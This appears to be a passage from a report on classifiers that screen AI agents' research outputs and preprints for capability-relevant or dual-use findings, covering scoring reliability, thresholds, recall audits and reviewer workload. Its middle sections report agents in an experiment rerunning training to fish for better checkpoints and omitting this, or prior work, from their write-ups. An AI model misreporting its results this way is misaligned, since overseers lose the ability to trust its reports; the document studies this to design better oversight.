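Sharma and colleagues took the 1,000 most recent of the 2,361 preprints that passed the filter and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, score each title and abstract on 17 criteria. Nine criteria cover recognised types of dual-use research, such as making a pathogen more virulent or more resistant to treatment. Three concern pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The team wrote the other five, which it calls governance criteria, to detect practical detail such as infectious doses or ways to obtain an agent outside regulated channels.

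Each score runs from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit and unambiguous evidence). A 3 means partial direct evidence or clear contextual evidence, which is evidence implied by the study's design. For example, using ferrets to study transmission implies a test of airborne spread. The model also had to give its evidence in a line or two, which makes a score easier to check.

GPT-4.1 scored every preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time because order can affect the scores. The system flagged a preprint if its mean score reached 3 on any criterion. It flagged 232 of the 1,000. Of these, 142 reached the cutoff on a pandemic criterion, 114 on a dual-use criterion and 53 on a governance criterion. Thirteen reached it on all three types of criteria.

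A paper's topic can be enough to trigger a flag, so a flag does not mean that the paper is dangerous. The team also ran the system on a study of how a bat coronavirus might spread to people. The study has a clear public health purpose, but the system flagged its abstract because it describes how the virus suppresses immune defences and infects new hosts. Research meets one of the pandemic criteria simply by involving a pathogen that could spread widely among people. A criterion such as "concerns training efficiency" would have the same weakness in AI research.

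The four-question rubric for AI research requires a yes to every question, so the lowest of the four scores should decide the result. If a model scored an output 5 for reusability, 4 for usefulness beyond the safety behaviour, 4 for the size of the gain and 0 for being unpublished, Sharma and colleagues' rule of flagging on any criterion would flag it, although it only repeats a known method. A laboratory could treat a lowest score of 3 or more as relevant, 1 or less as not relevant, and anything in between as uncertain.

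The output format can also hide errors. To save space, GPT-4.1 listed only the criteria it scored 1 or higher, and the software filled in zeros for the rest. If the model skipped a criterion, the record would look the same as if it had scored it 0. A flagging classifier should have to answer every question, and the software should treat a missing answer as uncertain.

Small changes to the instructions can have large effects. In another of Dong's experiments, a model looked for defects in short programs. When Dong added one sentence telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover, the number of defective programs it flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. Flags on correct programs rose by 12.5 percentage points, although that increase could be due to chance. A laboratory that edits its rubric should test the classifier again, even if the edit looks like a clarification.

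### The two control groups

Sharma and colleagues compared the screened preprints with 500 random bioRxiv preprints that the keyword filter had rejected and with 500 random preprints from arXiv, a server that mostly hosts physics, mathematics and computer science. Both groups should contain little dual-use biology. The researchers also had a second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss:120b, score the screened preprints.

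| Group | Mean score over 17 criteria |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.001 |
| bioRxiv, rejected by the filter | 0.020 |
| bioRxiv, screened, scored by gpt-oss:120b | 0.19 |
| bioRxiv, screened, scored by GPT-4.1 | 1.16 |

The low control scores suggest that the models respond to a paper's subject rather than giving every paper middling scores, but the keyword filter may still have missed some relevant papers. A mean of 0.020 across 500 preprints and 17 criteria is about 170 points in total. Since a score of 3 on one criterion is enough for a flag, more than 50 of those preprints could have deserved one, or none. The team also found that every group differed significantly from random scoring, which would average 2.5, but a model that gave every paper a zero would also pass that test.

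The sixfold difference between the two models matters more for anyone who wants to build such a system, because a cutoff of 3 would probably flag far fewer papers with the open model, even though both models scored the same preprints on the same scale. The difference also makes the control groups harder to interpret, because the paper gives one mean for each group without naming the model that produced it. The screened preprints scored about 58 times as high as the rejected ones if that model was GPT-4.1, but only about ten times as high if it was the open model.

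No large group of human experts checked the scores, so we don't know how many of the 232 flags were correct or how many papers the system should have flagged but didn't. The models also saw only titles and abstracts, while the details that matter most for misuse are usually in the methods section, the supplements or the code.

### Scoring the same item more than once

A score is of little use if the model gives a different one the next time. To measure how well the three runs agreed, Sharma and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is defined as

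α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between runs and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. On an ordered scale like this one, scores of 0 and 5 count as a larger disagreement than scores of 2 and 3. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommends at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones.

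Alpha is stricter than percent agreement when relevant items are rare. Suppose a model sorts 100 outputs twice. Both runs label the same 2 outputs relevant and the same 96 harmless, and they disagree on the last 2. The runs agree on 98% of outputs, but with so few relevant labels, chance would produce disagreement on only about 5.8% of outputs. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.02 / 0.058, or about 0.66.

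GPT-4.1's alphas ranged from 0.33 to 0.797 across the 17 criteria. The highest was just short of the level for reliable conclusions, and eight reached 0.67 after rounding. The open model's alphas ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. The paper's summary reports that ten of them were 0.67 or above, but the individual figures in the paper show only five.

Both models were fairly consistent on whether a paper involved a potential pandemic pathogen, with alphas of 0.78 and 0.84. They were much less consistent on whether it described routes for making or acquiring a dangerous agent, with alphas of 0.33 and 0.31. Sharma and colleagues attribute the weak results on the governance criteria partly to loose definitions. In the rubric for AI research, the disputed second question, about usefulness beyond the safety behaviour, is the most likely to have the same problem.

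GPT-4.1 is well behind the current models, and a newer one might give more consistent scores. Those scores would not necessarily be more accurate, because a model that misunderstands a criterion can make the same mistake every time.

Repeated readings can also catch more problems. Dong flagged an item if any reading found a serious problem, rather than averaging the readings. The items were short Python programs written by a model, of which 150 were correct and 110 were defective but had passed the visible tests and failed only hidden ones. A single reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0%, but they also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs.

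If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching a given defect, eight readings would catch about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸). The actual figure was half that because the model kept missing the same defects. Pooling 20 readings from three different models raised recall to 48.2%, but also raised false flags to 36.0%. These percentages are for finding bugs, so they don't apply to judging capability relevance. But a model judging relevance would probably also repeat its mistakes, which is a reason to use more than one model.

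When a classifier scores the same output several times, averaging the scores can give the opposite result from flagging the output if any score reaches the cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, scores of 1, 1 and 5 have a mean of 2.3, so averaging would not flag the output, even though the 5 indicates strong evidence. A laboratory could treat outputs with widely spread scores as uncertain and send them to restricted review, even if their mean is low.

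### From a score to a route

The threshold turns the combined score into a decision. Reading this score as a probability can be misleading, as O'Brien and colleagues' classifier shows. They set its threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%. A laboratory has to choose its threshold based on the classifier's measured errors and how serious each kind of mistake is, and choose it again whenever the model changes.

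The threshold can decide which model looks better. In Dong's tests on short programs, the auditor labelled each problem as either advisory or serious enough to block the work. When Dong counted only the blocking problems, the regular auditor caught 30.0% of the defective programs over eight readings, while a different model caught about 3.6%. When Dong counted both kinds, the second model caught more of the defective programs, 59.1% against 34.5%, but it also flagged more of the correct ones, 34.0% against 19.3%. The comparison is not clean, because the two models ran with different sampling settings. Still, a laboratory that compared models at a single threshold could easily discard the one that would catch more defective programs at another.

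The last stage determines what happens to the output. Sharma and colleagues' system only flags outputs, though they suggest that biosafety committees could use the scores to decide what experts should read first. Dong's auditing system is a better example of routing. Ordinary software makes the decision by applying rules in a fixed order. If an automatic check fails, the work stops regardless of the language model's result. If only the language model flags a problem, the work either stops or goes to a person, depending on a setting.

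A flagging system could work the same way, with software choosing the route from the recorded scores. Items the model failed to score because of a crash or garbled answer should go to restricted review by default. The explanations need the same protection as the outputs, since a line of evidence explaining why a training trick works may reveal the trick. A laboratory could also add a separate route for uncertain items, as in the three-way sorting of diplomatic cables.

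### Why measurements should outweigh claims

The classifier will often read a write-up by the same agent that ran the experiment. InnovationEval, an experiment Epoch AI published in October 2026, shows how unreliable these write-ups can be (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It tested whether agents could match a recent human invention without having seen it. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and instructions to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong baseline.

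On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar training times, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better, and their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them in its write-up only briefly and only for some measurements, while Sol left them out of its own. Epoch could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

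Suppose a method has no effect, and its score varies from run to run according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average run, and a classifier given only that score will mistake the difference for an improvement. The bundle therefore has to include abandoned and repeated runs, so that the classifier can compare the average of all ten with the baseline's average.

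A write-up that overclaims mainly causes false positives. Omissions are more dangerous, because a safety agent may have sped up training without mentioning it, and the gain would then show up only in the measurements. The classifier should therefore start from the measured scores, training times and number of runs, and use the write-up mainly to find out what the agent changed.

Language models are poor at extracting such figures from long records. In one of Dong's tests, a model read 120-row tables, some with planted errors. It missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled. Finding either error requires comparing many rows. A training log is also a long table, so ordinary code should calculate the gain and pass the result to the model.

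The measurements can be wrong. Dong also tested a program that checks whether every number in a report matches its source. It caught all 49 cases in which the report, the results file and the log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong number. A language model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the right answer from the code, and 21 of its explanations were sound. But these were small calculations, and no model can work out the result of a training run from its code. If a flag depends on a surprising number, the laboratory may have to repeat the run.

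A poor result is also weak evidence that an idea is worthless. While Epoch was finishing its study, Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments, although the method had worked for its human inventors. A classifier that used only measured gains would have labeled this attempt harmless. If the idea had been unpublished, the attempt would have belonged in the uncertain group. InnovationEval covers only one invention and a handful of models, so it can't show how often agents abandon good ideas.

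### Judging novelty

The rubric for AI research requires the classifier to determine whether a finding is new. Sharma and colleagues did not need this step, because their criteria apply to both known and unknown biology.

Write-ups are also a bad guide to whether a method is new. Both agents in Epoch's main experiment barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their own reasoning showed that their methods drew on it. GPT-6 Astra, another of the newer models, got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, and it did not mention SDPO in its write-up either. Epoch noticed partly because Astra had searched the starting code for "SDPO". A classifier that reads the transcripts can pick up such clues, but one that reads only the write-up might flag a public method as a discovery.

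The classifier needs to search the literature because its own knowledge stops at the date of its training data. SDPO appeared in January 2026, and a model trained before then would mistake it for something new. But a detailed query to a public search engine could itself reveal the finding, so it would be safer to search a local copy of recent papers. The surveys that Anthropic's librarian agents wrote before each set of experiments could be a starting point, although they cover methods for fixing alignment failures and would miss much of the work on training efficiency. No search of published work can show whether a competitor has already found the same thing and kept it secret.

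## How many relevant findings are missed, and how to tell

Reviewers notice a classifier's false alarms as they work through the flagged outputs, but the findings it misses go to the research team among thousands of harmless outputs, where nobody looks for them.

Suppose that a laboratory's agents produce 10,000 outputs a week and that 2% of them are capability-relevant. The classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless outputs. These invented figures give the following week:

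| | Capability-relevant | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 180 out of 670, or 27%. The 20 misses make up 0.2% of the unflagged outputs, so someone reading those outputs at random would find about one miss in every 470.

### Why reading the flagged outputs is not enough

Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, had a language model read the full text of more than 120,000 papers and decide which ones involved AI. It flagged 11% of them. They checked 200 of the flagged papers by hand and confirmed 195, a precision of about 97%. This check doesn't measure recall, because a sample of flagged papers can't show how many AI papers the model missed.

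The researchers don't report checking by hand any of the papers the model had not flagged. They had a second model label 500 random papers, and it agreed with the first on 468 (93.6%), mostly papers with no AI in them. The team compared a further classification on 31 papers, which suggests that both models had labelled those 31 as AI-related. If so, the models disagreed on about as many papers (32) as they both flagged. The researchers don't say which model was right about those 32, so the first model's recall remains unknown. The control groups in the bioRxiv screening study have a similar gap, because models, not people, scored the rejected preprints.

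Bianchini and colleagues did measure recall for another filter, which looked for papers that had used a supercomputer by searching the acknowledgements for words such as "HPC". The team got lists of registered supercomputer users at two universities, collected the users' papers and had a language model read the full texts. The model found 216 papers that reported using a supercomputer, and the filter had caught 150 of them, or 69%. The filter had no false positives, so most people who looked only at its flagged papers would have thought it excellent. The other 66 papers mentioned the supercomputer in a part of the text that the filter did not search.

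The user lists made this test possible because they did not depend on the filter. The 69% could still be too high, since the count leaves out any paper that both the filter and the language model missed.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that setting a useful upper limit on the number of missed findings requires reading some unflagged outputs. Suppose two weeks have identical flagged outputs, but the unflagged outputs are all harmless in one week and all relevant in the other. Someone who reads only the flagged outputs can't tell the two weeks apart, so any limit they set has to hold for both. In the example, they would have to allow for 9,330 misses, which means recall could be as low as 2%.

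### Estimating misses from a sample

The remedy is an audit sample, in which people read a random selection of unflagged outputs and count the relevant ones. Suppose a fraction q of the unflagged pile is relevant. The chance that n random outputs include no relevant one is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were large, a clean sample would be unlikely, so a clean sample is evidence that q is small. To get a limit with 95% confidence, set the chance to 5%:

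(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 300 clean reads, the miss rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. That sounds reassuring, but 1% of 9,330 is 93 outputs. The reviewers have found 180 relevant outputs, so the guaranteed recall is only 180 / (180 + 93), or about 66%. To rule out more than 20 misses, the laboratory needs 3/n to be at most 20/9,330, which takes about 1,400 clean reads. This is twice as many outputs as the reviewers read in the flagged queue. (An exact calculation for a pile of this size brings it down to about 1,240.)

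If the sample contains a relevant output, the limit rises quickly. The table shows what the laboratory could claim with 95% confidence for each result.

| Relevant outputs found in the sample | 300 reads: most misses possible | Lowest recall | 1,400 reads: most misses possible | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 66% | 20 | 90% |
| 1 | 147 | 55% | 32 | 85% |
| 2 | 194 | 48% | 42 | 81% |
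| 3 | 239 | 43% | 52 | 78% |

The first row is less likely than it looks. If the classifier misses 20 outputs, a sample of 300 will contain none of them about half the time, and a sample of 1,400 only about 4% of the time. The larger sample will contain three misses on average, and the laboratory can then guarantee a recall of only 78%, although the true figure is 90%. To guarantee 90%, it would need a better classifier or a much larger sample.

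Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample with no missed findings can give a misleading impression of perfect recall. In the example, a laboratory that read 300 outputs a week would get such a sample about every other week.

Choosing what to read more cleverly helps only so much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that even an auditor who picks each item based on the previous ones must read a number of unflagged items roughly proportional to the size of the pile divided by the number of misses to be ruled out. With the figures above, an auditor who should succeed 95% of the time when there are no misses must read at least about 400 items on average. This holds if the auditor can assume nothing about where misses are likely to be. An auditor who suspects that most of them scored just below the threshold can read more outputs from that range and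 weight the results accordingly. But an unanticipated kind of finding may have a very low score, so the auditor also needs to read some of the rest of the pile.

The laboratory can also combine samples from several weeks. Five weeks of 300 reads each, with no misses found, are worth as much as 1,500 reads with no misses, provided that the classifier and the agents' work stayed much the same. Studying each miss and fixing the classifier right away is a good use of a miss, but the laboratory then has to test the new version on a fresh sample, because it designed that version using the answers from the old one.

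These figures assume that auditors recognise every relevant output they read. If they recognise only a fraction s of them, the limit on misses must be divided by s. Legal research suggests that s can be low. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. If auditors missed 20%, 300 clean reads would allow up to 116 misses and guarantee a recall of 61%. If they missed 75%, the guaranteed recall would fall to about 33%. Nobody has measured how well people recognise capability-relevant findings in agents' logs.

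### What lawyers accept as enough

The method comes from lawsuits in which one side must hand over all its relevant documents and uses software to find them among millions. Lawyers learned early that they could not trust their own impression of how well a search had worked. In a 1985 experiment described by Ahmadia and colleagues, experienced lawyers searched a real set of documents by keyword and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, when they had found about 20%.

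Courts now sometimes order a party to sample the documents its search left out. According to the text on FindLaw, a January 2023 order in Deal Genius v. O2COOL required Deal Genius to review a sample of the documents that had not matched certain search queries from O2COOL. Lawyers call this an elusion test because it counts the documents that eluded the search.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out a fuller procedure in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018). A party that uses software to exclude documents must draw 500 documents from those it found relevant, 500 from those that a human reviewer rejected and 2,000 from those that the software excluded. An expert then labels the 3,000 documents, mixed together, without knowing which group each came from. The party scales up the counts to estimate recall. With a sample of 2,000 from the 9,330 unflagged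 outputs in the example, each relevant output found would stand for about 4.7 misses. If the sample contained four relevant outputs, the estimated recall would be about 91%.

Mixing the samples is worth copying because an auditor who knows that the classifier let an output through may be inclined to agree with that decision. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a second pass in which the reviewers see the original labels, reconsider any disagreements, and log every answer they change.

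The Illinois order describes a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but a lower figure can be acceptable and a higher one inadequate, depending on how many documents the search missed and whether they add anything new. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the document-review company Relativity, also reject a fixed target of 75% or 80%, because they think the effort should depend on what is at stake. Grossman, who signed the Illinois order as special master, and Cormack note in *Vetting and Validation of AI Enabled Tools* (2021) that no recognised body had set a standard.

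Recall estimates can be very imprecise. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which 2% are relevant, as in the example here. Reviewers sample 1,500 documents that the software rejected and find 10 relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 83%. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the total number of relevant documents as known, when it is also an estimate.

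Researchers in the field have complained about false precision. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately a sample can measure recall. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. In the example, 2% of the unflagged pile is 187 outputs, nearly as many as the week's total of relevant outputs. But a sample of that size with no relevant outputs would put the number missed at no more than about 12, far fewer than the stated margin implies.

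A laboratory has a reason to want recall above 80%, because searching again can't undo a miss once the finding has spread. In a legal review under the Illinois court's procedure, a party that has missed too much has to keep searching, and the other side gets the documents late.

### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more relevant outputs at the price of more false alarms. How low it should go depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let p be the probability that an output is relevant, c the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss. Flagging the output wastes c if it turns out to be harmless, which is an expected cost of (1 − p)c. Letting it through costs m if it turns out to be relevant, which is an expected cost of pm. Flagging is the cheaper choice when pm is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

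p > c / (c + m)

If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the laboratory should flag outputs that are more likely relevant than not. If a miss is 50 times as bad, it should flag any output with more than a 1/51 (about 2%) chance of being relevant.

That is also the base rate in the example, so an output would be a borderline case if the classifier had learned nothing about it. If each miss counts as 50 false alarms, the classifier's 490 false alarms and 20 misses are equivalent to 1,490 false alarms. Flagging everything would be equivalent to 9,800 and flagging nothing to 10,000, so the classifier is well worth using.

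By the same arithmetic, the classifier stops being useful if a miss is more than about 470 times as bad as a false alarm. The average unflagged output has a 0.2% chance of being relevant, so beyond that ratio even it is worth flagging, and cleared reviewers would do better to read everything. A laboratory that believes its misses are this serious needs a more accurate classifier, since moving this one's threshold won't help much.

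The rule works only if p is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 2% of the outputs given a probability of 2% are relevant. Raw scores may not be calibrated, so the laboratory has to label a sample of outputs at each score and see what share is relevant.

A common mistake is to calibrate on a test set in which half the outputs are relevant. In the example only 2% are, so the odds of relevance are 49 times higher in the test set, and the odds implied by a score must be divided by 49 to apply to the real stream. A score that means 50% on the test set therefore means 2% in the real stream, which is right at the threshold. A laboratory that skipped this correction and flagged everything above 2% on the test-set scale would flag outputs with a real probability as low as 0.04%.

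Calibration is hardest to check at the low end, where the threshold lies. If 100 outputs each have a 2% chance of being relevant, there is a 13% chance that none of them is. A laboratory that read those 100 and found none relevant might conclude that it could safely raise the threshold. Outputs above the threshold get labels from restricted review without extra work, but those below it get labels only from the audit sample.

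### Why relevant findings slip through

Some misses are ordinary misreadings, which a better model would avoid. Even a careful expert would overlook others, so an audit sample may not reveal them.

Some findings may be missed because their value becomes clear only later. The transformer had a modest advantage in tiny models and a very large one at scale, so an early log would have understated its value. Predicting which papers will be influential is hard for the same reason. *MIRAI* (2026) reviews several attempts, some of which need citation data gathered years after publication. One that used only the text reached a rank correlation of 0.436 (1 would be a perfect ordering) between predicted and actual citations in computational linguistics. In *LLM4Impact* (2026), the typical error in predicting a paper's citations, on a logarithmic scale, grew from 0.68 for the first year to 0.92 for the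 fifth. This evidence is indirect, because citations measure attention and not capability relevance, but it suggests that a paper's text contains only part of the information a classifier would need.

A laboratory can rescore its stored outputs whenever a related idea proves valuable. By then the team will have had any newly flagged output for months, but the laboratory can still keep it from spreading further.

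Findings are also missed because outputs that are harmless on their own can reveal a trick when read together. Suppose one agent's configuration file specifies an unusual order for the training data, but the run stops early and shows no gain. An agent on another project uses the same order and records only that training took half as long as expected. The first output shows no gain and the second includes nothing to reuse, so each fails one of the rubric's four questions and neither is flagged. A colleague who reads both can still work out the trick.

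Scoring every combination is impractical because 9,330 unflagged outputs form about 43.5 million pairs. Running the classifier on each whole project would catch combinations within a project, but it would miss the pair in this example unless the classifier also recorded unexplained gains and searched other projects for possible causes. An audit sample of single outputs would also miss the pair, since each piece is harmless when read alone.

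The last cause is novelty that the rubric doesn't cover. Its third question asks for a gain in equivalent compute, which assumes that an older method can reach the same performance. If an agent gets a model to do something that no earlier method could do, there is nothing to compare it with. New vocabulary causes similar trouble for simple filters. When Bianchini and colleagues also searched for AI papers with a list of 203 keywords, they missed 5,312 of the 14,004 papers that the language model had labelled as AI-related, often because those papers used their own field's terms for the methods. A language model handles unfamiliar words better, but it still follows a rubric written by people who had certain kinds of findings in mind.

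### Planted test items

A laboratory can plant known relevant outputs in the stream and count how many the classifier flags. This measures recall directly and needs far fewer items than an audit sample, because every planted item is relevant. If the classifier flags all of 29 planted items, the same calculation as before gives 95% confidence that recall on such items is above 90%. The audit sample needed about 1,400 clean reads to support a similar claim.

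A miss rate measured on test items applies only to findings like those items. The easiest items to collect are findings the classifier has already caught, but these are a biased sample because the classifier is already known to detect them. Items from the audit sample are better, though a laboratory will collect only a few a month. People can also write test items, but they will mostly think of the kinds of findings the rubric already describes.

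Varying each item makes the test harder. An agent could reword a relevant log, move the key line to another file or remove the sentence that mentions the gain. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to use such a test to calculate a limit on the share of variants that are missed, and a stricter limit on the share of findings with at least one missed variant. The stricter limit is more useful here because one missed variant is enough to leak the finding. Both limits cover only the kinds of variation the laboratory chose beforehand.

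Finding suitable test material is also difficult. A published trick fails the rubric's fourth question, so the classifier should not flag it unless the laboratory removes it from the literature the classifier can search. Even then, the model may remember it from training. Unpublished tricks avoid this problem, but a test set made of them would give everyone who runs the test access to the laboratory's secrets.

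### A second classifier

Several recent studies show that language models' mistakes are far from independent. If they were independent, adding a second classifier with 90% recall would mean that only 1% of relevant outputs escaped both, and the 20 misses in the example would fall to 2.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated the errors of ten language-model judges were. The average correlation between two judges was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Ten judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a larger loss, with nine judges from seven model families equivalent to between 2 and 2.5 independent votes.

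Choosing better models doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found the stronger correlation among accurate frontier judges even when the judges came from different providers. Using a different type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge tended to be wrong in the same places. It could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or something in the rubrics.

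None of these studies tested capability relevance, but their figures give a rough idea of what to expect. If the two classifiers' misses had a correlation of 0.21, both would miss 0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.9%, of relevant outputs. That is about 6 misses a week instead of 20. If false alarms were correlated to the same degree, they would rise from 490 to about 860.

This calculation assumes that a flag from either classifier is enough. Requiring a majority vote would lose much of the benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, less than the best single model at 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a legal exam nobody knows which model to believe, but a flagging system can send any disagreement to a cleared reviewer, although this makes the review queue longer.

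Comparing what two classifiers catch also gives an estimate of misses without an audit, but the estimate is likely to be too low because outputs that are hard for one classifier tend to be hard for the other. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If each classifier catches 180 relevant outputs and 166 of them are the same, the method estimates a total of 180 × 180 / 166, or about 195. The classifiers have found 194 between them, so the estimate implies that they have missed one. With the correlation above, they have missed six.

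### Testing on old papers

A laboratory could test whether a classifier recognises valuable findings before their value is obvious by running it on papers from an earlier year. The laboratory would include papers that came to nothing, and label each one by whether it later proved important. It would give the classifier only information available at the time. The classifier's recall would be the share of the important papers that it flagged.

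Testing a model on past papers can overstate how many relevant findings it would catch, because its training data may include what happened after those papers were published. A model trained in 2026, for example, will flag the 2017 transformer paper from memory. *PreScience* (2026) compared how well three models predicted the content of new papers from the month before and the month after their training data ended. The scores differed by only about 1% to 3%, and one model did slightly better on the later papers. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is little evidence of how much a model has memorized about famous older papers, which appear in thousands of later texts. A paper published a month before training ended has hardly been discussed anywhere.

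The laboratory can avoid the problem by using papers that appeared after the model's training ended, but it then has to wait to learn which of them mattered. Bianchini and colleagues count a paper as novel if it introduces a term that at least five other papers use within five years. After five years, the laboratory would have long since replaced the model it was testing. A one-year wait is more practical but favours ideas that catch on quickly.

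Labels based on later papers have their own bias. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) scores research proposals by their similarity to papers published the following year, and acknowledges that this rewards mainstream and incremental work. A classifier that did well on a test built from such labels might still miss unusual ideas. The test would also leave out ideas that companies kept secret, which may include some of the most valuable ones. Published papers are also easier to judge than logs, because the researchers have already worked out what they found and why it matters.

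The test is still worth running, because planted items and audit samples both depend on what people consider relevant today. A poor result would be more informative than a good one, because a classifier that misses important old papers even with hindsight will probably do worse on new findings.

### When one miss outweighs the average

Recall counts every relevant finding equally, but some are worth far more than others. Suppose 199 of the week's 200 relevant findings would each save a competitor a few weeks, and the other would save two years. A classifier that catches the 199 but misses the other has a recall of 99.5%. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes account for most of the measured progress in training efficiency, which suggests that such weeks are realistic, although most weeks will contain no finding of that size.

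The most valuable findings may also be the easiest to miss, because they are more likely to be of a new kind or to show their advantage only at scale. If so, recall on these findings is lower than overall recall. A laboratory might see only one or two of them a year, which is too few to measure this recall by sampling ordinary outputs.

Even at 90% recall, the risk of missing a major finding grows with the number of findings. If each has an independent 10% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one of seven is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. After discovering a miss, the laboratory can't make people forget the idea, but it can restrict the files and ask the team to keep quiet. These steps are worth taking because an unflagged output goes first to colleagues, not to the public.

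An audit sample does little to prevent this. Reading 300 of the 9,330 unflagged outputs will uncover, on average, 0.6 of the 20 misses, and the team may have already read any miss the audit finds. Holding back all the unflagged outputs until the audit is finished would help only with the misses that happen to be in the sample.

The cost rule can take these differences into account if m varies from output to output. For a small speed-up, a miss might be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, which gives the 2% threshold. For a possible new architecture or scaling rule, it might be 1,000 times as bad, and the laboratory should flag anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being real. The classifier would have to estimate both how likely a finding is to be relevant and how valuable it would be if it held up. The second estimate will be rough, but a laboratory that uses a single threshold assumes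 that all findings are equally valuable.

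## How much human reading remains

Under automated flagging, people still have to read the relevant outputs that the classifier flagged, the harmless ones that it flagged by mistake, and the audit sample of unflagged ones. The weekly workload W is the sum:

W = N × [b × r + (1 − b) × f] + n

Here N is the number of outputs, b the base rate, r the recall, f the share of harmless outputs that the classifier flags, and n the size of the audit sample.

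In the example of 10,000 outputs a week, the classifier flags 180 relevant outputs and 490 harmless ones. People read these and an audit sample of 300, for a total of 970. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 323 hours, or eight full-time reviewers. Reading everything would take 83 reviewers. The 20 minutes is a guess, and the total scales with it. An audit of 1,400 outputs, which supports a much stronger claim about recall, would raise the total to 690 hours, or 17 reviewers.

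A small group of agents could produce this much. Arcadia's agents each submitted about 2.5 pull requests an hour, so 24 agents working around the clock at that rate would produce 10,000 a week. At $4 an hour, the rate for Anthropic's agents, their work would cost about $16,000. Human review would cost about $48,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its human researchers. A pull request may take less time to read than the full record of a run, but the reading could easily cost more than the research.

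### Moving the threshold

To see how fast the reading grows as the threshold falls, suppose that the scores of relevant and harmless outputs follow two normal distributions of equal width, far enough apart to give the example's 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate. With the same audit sample of 300, other thresholds would give these results:

| Harmless outputs flagged | Recall | Relevant outputs missed | Outputs read | Hours | Reviewers |
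|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 55 | 543 | 181 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 90% | 20 | 970 | 323 | 8 |
| 10% | 95% | 10 | 1,470 | 490 | 12 |
| 20% | 98% | 4 | 2,456 | 819 | 20 |

Going from 5% to 10% catches ten more findings but adds 490 false alarms, or 49 per extra finding. Going from 10% to 20% adds more than 150 false alarms per extra finding. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the first increase is barely worthwhile and the second is not.

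The number of outputs reviewers read changes by a much smaller factor than the base rate does. If only 2 in 1,000 outputs were relevant instead of 20, reviewers would still read 817 a week, because nearly all the false alarms would remain. If 10% were relevant, they would read 1,650. When relevant findings are rare, the best way to save reading time is to reduce false alarms. Each percentage point off the false-positive rate saves about 33 hours a week.

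### The State Department's diplomatic cables

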